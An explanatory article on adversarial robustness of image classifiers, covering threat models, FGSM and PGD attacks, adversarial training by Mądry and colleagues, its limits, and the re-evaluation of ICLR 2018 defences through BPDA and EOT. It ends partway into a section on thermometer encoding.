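# Adversarial robustness under adaptive attack: adversarial training, TRADES and the limits of guarantees

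## Adversarial examples and what a robustness claim says

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. These classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. Such a network can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one after a change that no human viewer would notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong.

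Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" in work on deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Almost invisible changes to correctly labelled pictures made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the period, label them all "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

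Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and about half the answers were still right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, point out that standard training minimises the average error on typical data. That objective includes no adversary, so there is little reason to expect standard training to protect against one.

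### The threat model

No defence can protect a classifier from an attacker who may do anything, since such an attacker could replace the whole picture. A defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A malware author, for instance, gains only when a detector labels a malicious program harmless.

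For images, the limit on what the attacker may change is usually a number, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Write x for the original image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ for the change that the attacker adds. The threat model allows every δ whose size is at most ε, as long as the resulting values stay between 0 and 1. Two measures of size, or norms, dominate the literature:

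- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm the attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by up to ε.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the two images. Under this norm the attacker can spend the budget on a few large changes or spread it over many small ones.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses the budgets that have become customary. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to eight steps. The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. An attacker who could change every value by up to half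 its range could turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell what the picture had shown.

Researchers use these budgets for convenience, and real attackers need not stay within them. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They defend its use by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too, though withstanding them does not guarantee robustness in those conditions.

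The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to send the model inputs and observe its outputs. Another black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. This relies on the observation by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others.

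### A linear classifier, worked by hand

The simplest classifier already shows how many tiny changes add up. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to a constant b:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose that the correct class is the positive one. An attacker who adds δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an L-infinity budget each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the rest, so the most damaging choice is −ε wherever the weight is positive and +ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pulls the score down by ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is exactly

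ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. If every weight has size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. With ε = 8/255, about 0.0314, the score can shift by about 0.96. A correct score of 0.9 drops to about −0.06, and the classifier changes its answer. (The calculation assumes that no pixel value runs into the limits of 0 and 1, which could only make the shift smaller.)

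Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the worst case. The choice of norm also matters. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker's best move is to change the image in the direction of the weight vector, which shifts the score by 0.5 × √(Σ wᵢ²), or about 0.28. The classifier is therefore robust on this image under the L2 threat model but not under the L∞ one, although both are commonly used.

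Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They concluded more generally that the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget per pixel does not.

For a linear classifier, the worst case can be calculated exactly. An allowed change can shift the score by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, so if the score exceeds that sum, no allowed change can reverse its sign. A deep network has no such formula because its response to one pixel depends on all the others, so an attacker has to search for a change that causes an error.

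### Searching for the worst case: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear near the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights, which the attacker does not change. L is the loss, which is large when the network's answer is badly wrong. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It contains one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the worst change derived above.

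Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. They took the success of such a crude attack as part of the evidence. Later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found more bends in that direction than in random ones. A linear estimate made at the original image can therefore be poor by the end of the FGSM step.

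Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and also used it to train networks against the worst loss it could reach. Its L-infinity form is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set if the step has left it. Under the L-infinity norm that operation is simple: any pixel value more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and the result must also stay between 0 and 1. The search usually begins at a random point inside the allowed set, and an attacker can repeat it from several such points. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and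 a budget of 8, counted in brightness steps. Seven steps could carry a pixel value 14 away from its starting point, so the projection does real work.

More steps improve PGD's search, but the loss it maximizes has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient-based search would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might still exist.

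### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. There are far too many allowed changes to check one by one. With a budget of eight brightness steps in either direction, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives on the order of 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images around a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

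An attack tests only the images along its search path. Finding an adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack can mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack counts both cases as successes, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given input. An input without a proof may still be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test images before any attack, an attack breaks 350 more, and proofs cover 300 of the remaining 550. Measured robust accuracy is then 55%, certified accuracy is 30%, and the true value lies between them. The gap can be wide in practice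 because certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind.

The upper bound can be just as loose, as the linear classifier shows. If its weights and constant are multiplied by 1,000, every score grows a thousandfold, but no decision changes and the same small change to the image still reverses the answer. The score of 0.9 is now 900, however, and with the usual loss the gradient contains a factor of about 10⁻³⁹¹, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, so they leave the image unchanged and the measured robust accuracy looks excellent. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients make attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and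 Hein, 2020) reports the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing the model's logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, by a constant made PGD effective again.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. They re-examined a defence that cleans images before classification. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its accuracy was 75% in an evaluation similar to the original and 0% under their stronger attack, with a budget of only two brightness steps. They still counted the defence as progress against black-box attackers. Because such judgements depend on the threat model, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*,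 ask for testable claims that state the accuracy, the norm and budget, and the attacker's access.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses the same procedure against every defence. The best-known example is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%.

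AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a most robust CIFAR-10 model for the L-infinity budget of 8/255 with 93.6% natural accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images, and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model therefore fails on at least 24.72% of the test images within that budget, and other attacks might succeed on some of the rest.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Against the rescaled linear classifier, an adaptive attacker would notice the enormous scores and divide them by 1,000. AutoAttack's scale-free loss now handles this rescaling, but a new defence may disrupt the search in a way that no fixed set of attacks yet covers. For this reason, RobustBench excludes models that randomise their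 computation, have zero gradients or run an optimisation procedure for each input. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each needs tuning to its target.

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, named after the author of an 1883 work, which says that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Cryptographers keep only the key secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace, unlike a leaked design. Carlini and colleagues apply the same test to classifiers. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows how it draws them. It may not rely on adding one fixed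 random vector to every output, because anyone who can query the model could work out the vector.

The assumption is also useful to people who have no particular attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a well-informed adversary looking for it may find it directly. Robustness to white-box attacks also implies robustness to black-box attacks within the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

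Still, the defender has the heavier burden of proof, because an attacker needs only one method that works while the defender has to show that none does. Without a certificate, the defender's best evidence is that a determined, well-informed attempt to break the defence has failed. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on unseen test data, because a defence that is changed afterwards has to be attacked again.

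## Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks (2017)

Mądry and colleagues first defined the property that a robust network should have, then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have it. Many early defences had instead blocked particular attacks, leaving open whether others would work. Mądry and colleagues' approach withstood the 2018 review by Athalye and colleagues. In 2023, Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi still called training against PGD the "gold standard" in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*.

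### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the data. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, in their case every δ with an L-infinity size of at most ε. E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. FGSM and PGD both approximate the inner maximum. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

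For the linear classifier worked by hand earlier, the inner maximum has a formula. The worst score for an image of the positive class is s(x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|, so adversarial training minimises the loss at that score. An image that scores 0.9 is classified correctly in ordinary training, but adversarial training uses its worst score, about −0.06, which is an error. Training can correct the error by raising the original score or by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights.

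For a deep network, training has to search for the worst change again and again. Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, sets out a single training step:

1. Draw a small random batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to find a change δ* that gives a high loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images x + δ*, and average it over the batch.
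4. Move the weights a small distance against that average gradient.

Each training step changes the weights, so the next one needs new adversarial examples. With seven PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps. They did not restart PGD within a training step, because each image would be used again later with a new random starting point.

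### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The third item in the list treats δ* as a constant, even though δ* depends on the weights and changing them may make a different δ the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966.

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image after the change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that a single δ* attains the maximum at the current weights. Danskin's theorem then gives

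∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

so the gradient at the worst altered image equals the gradient of the worst-case loss. The reason is geometric. With δ* held fixed, g can never exceed φ, because φ is the maximum, and the two are equal at the current weights. Two smooth functions that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch.

The theorem requires the set of allowed changes to be closed and bounded, which the perturbation budget ensures. It also requires the loss to have a continuous gradient. Real networks violate this condition because they commonly contain ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of several numbers. Both put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one.

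Another gap is that PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. Madry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that region, though this is a much weaker claim than the theorem's. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading if the inner solution is far from the best one, and notes that practitioners usually stop the inner search early. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses convergence with approximate maxima, but relies on a smoothness assumption that ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy.

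Mądry and colleagues also misapplied the theorem. They stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre and colleagues showed that this is false when several changes tie for the maximum. Cevher gives an example. Let the weight be a single number θ, let the change δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, including δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. A step against it makes θ negative, which increases |θ| however short the step is. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

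Latorre and colleagues built a training method that computes many maximisers and combines them into a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales signals inside a network) gained robustness faster early in training with this method. Plain PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of a descent guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. Mądry and colleagues had likewise reported in 2017 that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

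In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analysed a version of adversarial training in which an attacker and a trainer take turns making their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even with a linear classifier, although a robust equilibrium exists.

### The evidence that PGD finds the worst case

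The 100,000 restarts described earlier are the main evidence on the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues ran them on five test images from each dataset, using both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, and let PGD continue until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The PGD runs ended at different altered images, which lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set and at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. The loss dipped along the line between two of these images but stayed well above its level at a random point. PGD was therefore reaching many separate maxima with nearly equal loss.

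From this they conjectured that no first-order attacker, meaning one who uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand all first-order attackers. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects messages only against attackers with limited computing time. The comparison is loose because cryptographers limit how much an attacker can compute by any method, whereas the conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients, and real attackers can use other methods.

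The conjecture is unproven, and an experiment on ten images is limited evidence for it. If one random start in a million led to a much higher loss, the experiment would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Maximising the loss can also fail to produce the mislabelling an attacker wants. Mądry and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Cevher describes a picture of a dog and four possible labels. One altered image gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the network mislabels it, at a loss of 0.71. Another gets 0.26 for dog and at most 0.25 for any other label, so the network still labels it correctly, but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second image and fail. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum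 Game*, argue for this reason that attacker and trainer should not share one loss.

Later tests within the L-infinity norm nevertheless supported the conjecture. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran nine L-infinity attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had published. The network kept 89% accuracy under the strongest single attack, and 88% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all nine. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own network by the same method. It kept 98.5% accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients and 91.1% under PGD.

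### Network size and one-step training

A robust network has to give the same answer across a box of images around each example, so its decision boundary may need a more complicated shape than ordinary classification requires. Mądry and colleagues tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network, starting from two filters in the first layer and four in the second. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. The worst-case loss fell as the networks grew.

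Madry and colleagues compared a standard network on CIFAR-10 with one whose layers were ten times wider. After PGD training, natural accuracy was 79.4% for the standard network and 87.3% for the wide one. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy was 43.7% for the standard network and 45.8% for the wide one. Extra width therefore recovered much of the natural accuracy lost to adversarial training but added little robustness. With ordinary training, the wide network reached 95.2% natural accuracy and 3.5% under the same attack.

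Training on FGSM examples alone produced a network that resisted FGSM but not PGD. On CIFAR-10 the wide FGSM-trained network scored 90.3% on unmodified images, 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0.0% on PGD examples. Higher accuracy under attack than without it is a warning sign, because it suggests that the attack has made the images easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to the narrow range of changes FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes a related failure in which the network's gradients come to point towards harmless changes, so training on those changes teaches it little. When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is closer to linear and FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD, so it is a reasonable attack to train on.

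Cevher's figures show the collapse happening within a single training run. The accuracy of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network under ten steps of PGD peaked at 42.6% and fell to 1.5% by the end of training, while its accuracy on FGSM examples stayed close to 94%.

### The 2017 results

The table gives the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their PGD-trained networks. Except in the last row, the attacks are white-box.

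| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% | – |
| Strongest transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

For comparison, FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The CIFAR-10 result was far weaker than the MNIST one, and Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly further, and the best current models score about 30 points higher.

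Accuracy fell with every increase in the attacker's effort. On MNIST, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs of 100 steps multiplied the number of gradient computations by 50 and raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%. Restarts mattered more than the tightly clustered losses might suggest, because small differences in loss can determine whether an image close to the decision boundary is misclassified. With 40 steps, about one test image in 36 was still classified correctly after one run of PGD but not after 20.

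To see how much further accuracy would drop, Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack the networks. For MNIST, they kept one network's weights secret until October 2017 and accepted white-box attacks through the project page *mnist challenge* (2017) until May 2022. The strongest attack that Schott and colleagues could cite in 2018 reduced accuracy to 88.79%, only half a point below the original result.

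### What the guarantee covers

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their approach specifies a "concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". Such a guarantee would follow if the cross-entropy loss stayed below ln 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change to an image. The correct label would then always have a probability above one half, so no allowed change could cause an error, whatever method the attacker used.

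However, nobody measured the quantity in that condition. PGD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum loss, so the reported accuracies do not prove that the network is robust on any particular image. Even a perfect search would cover only the images it was run on. The training objective is also an average, which can be low even when the network fails completely on some images, as it did on at least 10.7% of the MNIST test set.

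Robustness on the training images only partly carries over to new ones. Cevher reports a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network whose test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 46.7% and then fell to 39.9% as training continued, a decline known as robust overfitting. In a variant where the attacker maximises the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, instead of the cross-entropy, accuracy fell only from a slightly lower peak of 45.7% to 45.4%.

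The guarantee also fails just beyond the training budget. Schott and colleagues found that half of the MNIST test images had an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.34, so the published network's accuracy falls from 88% at 0.30 to 50% at 0.34. Training with a larger budget did not help. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the training with ε = 0.4, and accuracy fell to 11.35% with or without an attack. That is exactly the share of ones among the test digits, so the network was probably classifying every image as a one. They thought this understandable because changes of that size are so visible. But the task is still solvable at 0.4, because most MNIST pixels are fully black or white and rounding each value at 0.5 would undo the change, so the fault seems to lie in the training.

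### Attacks in other norms

The same networks were much less robust to attacks that limited changes under other norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. Sharma and Chen attacked the MNIST network without using its weights, by transferring adversarial examples built on three undefended networks with an attack that favours a small L1 norm. At one setting, 94.5% of the examples fooled the defended network. Their average L1 norm was 34, while the training budget of 0.3 per pixel allows up to 235 across the 784 pixels. However, the largest change to any single pixel averaged as much as 0.97, so these attacks fall outside the original threat model and do not refute the L-infinity result.

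Schott and colleagues, and Tramèr and Boneh, measured white-box robustness under fixed perturbation budgets. Each figure below is the accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks.

| MNIST network | L-infinity (0.3) | L2 | L1 (10) | L0 (12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Mądry and colleagues, tested by Schott and colleagues | 88% | 35% (budget 1.5) | – | 0% |
| Ordinary network, Schott and colleagues | 0% | 8% (budget 1.5) | – | 19% |
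| Retrained by the same recipe, Tramèr and Boneh | 91.1% | 11.3% (budget 2) | 12.1% | – |
| Ordinary network, Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0% | 8.5% (budget 2) | 12.4% | – |

The defended network did worse than the undefended one under L0 and no better under L1. The overall size of the changes cannot explain this, because the network withstands large changes spread thinly over the image but fails under smaller ones concentrated on a few pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, more than four times the L2 budgets in the table.

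Mądry and colleagues had themselves found the likely cause when they inspected the trained weights. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter works as a threshold and outputs zero until a pixel is bright enough. Tramèr and Boneh located the thresholds at brightnesses of 0.3 and 0.7. Brightening a black pixel by up to 0.3 therefore never activates these filters, and a white pixel darkened by 0.3 stays above both thresholds. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can activate the filters by brightening six black pixels by 0.6 each.

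Thresholding alone gives some of the protection. Schott and colleagues trained a plain network that rounds every pixel to black or white, and it kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3. But when Mądry and colleagues built the thresholds in by hand, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

The thresholds also mask gradients. Below a threshold the filter's output is flat, so PGD gets a gradient of zero even when a larger change to that pixel would matter. This doesn't weaken the attack in the L-infinity case, where the attacker cannot cross the threshold anyway, but it weakens it greatly in the L2 case. On Tramèr and Boneh's network, PGD with an L2 budget of 2 left 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final predictions, left 14.0%. Mądry and colleagues had tested L2 robustness with PGD and reported good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. Their plot implied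 that fooling the network on a typical image took an L2 change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues, using the Boundary Attack, put the figure at 1.4.

This result limits the first-order conjecture. Mądry and colleagues regarded attackers without gradients as weaker than those with them, and the evidence supports this for L-infinity attacks on this network. But attacks without gradients were stronger under the L2 norm, which was not used in training, and a defender who had tested only gradient attacks would have overestimated L2 accuracy more than fivefold.

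Schott and colleagues describe the defence as overfitting to the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh find that description somewhat unfair, since the network does what its designers trained it to do. They also suggest why no training method may be able to resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. In their simplified model, which real images need not follow, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each correlate slightly with it. An L-infinity attacker can reverse all the weak features, and an L1 attacker can reverse the strong one. A positive example after the L-infinity attack then looks like a negative example after the L1 attack, with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. Any classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks cannot add up to more than 100%.

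Training against several norms helped but fell well short of the single-norm results. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on whichever of the L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks was strongest for each image. The network was 52.4% accurate against an attacker who could choose any of the three, and it still masked its gradients under L1 and L2.

On CIFAR-10 the problem appeared without gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the original one, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% against L1 changes of up to 7.84, and gradient attacks caused most of the drop. Accuracy was 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between L-infinity noise and a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels.

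## Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted nine papers proposing uncertified defences against white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine. They left out two accepted defences that came with proofs and one presented as robust only to black-box attacks. Complete code was public for only four of the nine, and Carlini and colleagues later reported that the team had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

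Each attack stayed within the threat model the defence's designers had chosen. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, picked at random, which is harder. Seven of the nine methods appeared robust because attacks on them relied on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept the accuracy their designers had reported.

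### Three causes and an attack for each

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as in the linear classifier with its scores multiplied by 1,000, or through training, as in networks trained on FGSM examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from the defence's design, and they found three causes of it.

The most common was a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. A rounded value stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has nothing to follow. Many defences of this kind clean the image with a preprocessing step g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that the derivative of g is 1:

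∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the real preprocessing on the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses that gradient to update x̂. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) extends this method to any layer of a network. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer, then uses the real layer in the forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and the approximation in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

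BPDA uses the smooth substitute only in the backward pass because the attacker needs the loss of the defended network. Using it in both passes would optimise the attack against a different network. When Athalye and colleagues tried this, the attack failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

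Randomness was the second cause. One defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it at random to 331, which allows 12,528 different patterns. An attacker who computes the gradient for one pattern learns little about the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead follows the average gradient over the distribution T from which the defence draws its random transformation t:

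∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to tₖ are k fresh draws from T. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss under 60% of the draws and lowers it equally under the other 40%. A single draw gives the wrong direction 40% of the time, whereas the average of 101 draws does so only about 2% of the time. The designers of the resizing defence had attacked a small fixed set of patterns and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a sample at each step, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues also object to the reasoning itself, since a defence that merely makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

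The third cause was very long computation. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to replace each input with a similar image that was natural according to the model. This replacement takes many steps, and the gradient through them is a product with one factor per step, so it vanishes or explodes. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

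Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave alone. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then follows the gradient of f(h(z)). In Defense-GAN the generator G already turns a list of numbers z into an image, so it can serve as h. The attacker starts from a digit x and looks for the z that minimises

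‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new image close to x. The second is small when the classifier mislabels the image, and the constant c balances the two. This search succeeded on every digit, with changes only about 1.4 times as large as those needed for an undefended classifier.

However, those images would fool only an ideal version of Defense-GAN. The real one searches imperfectly for the nearest image that G can produce, so it moves even images that G produced itself, which undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which fooled the real system on 45% of the digits. They count this as their one partial break. Oddly, the defence's remaining accuracy came from an error in its own search.

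### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones to counter the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, blamed for adversarial examples. It reported that this raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

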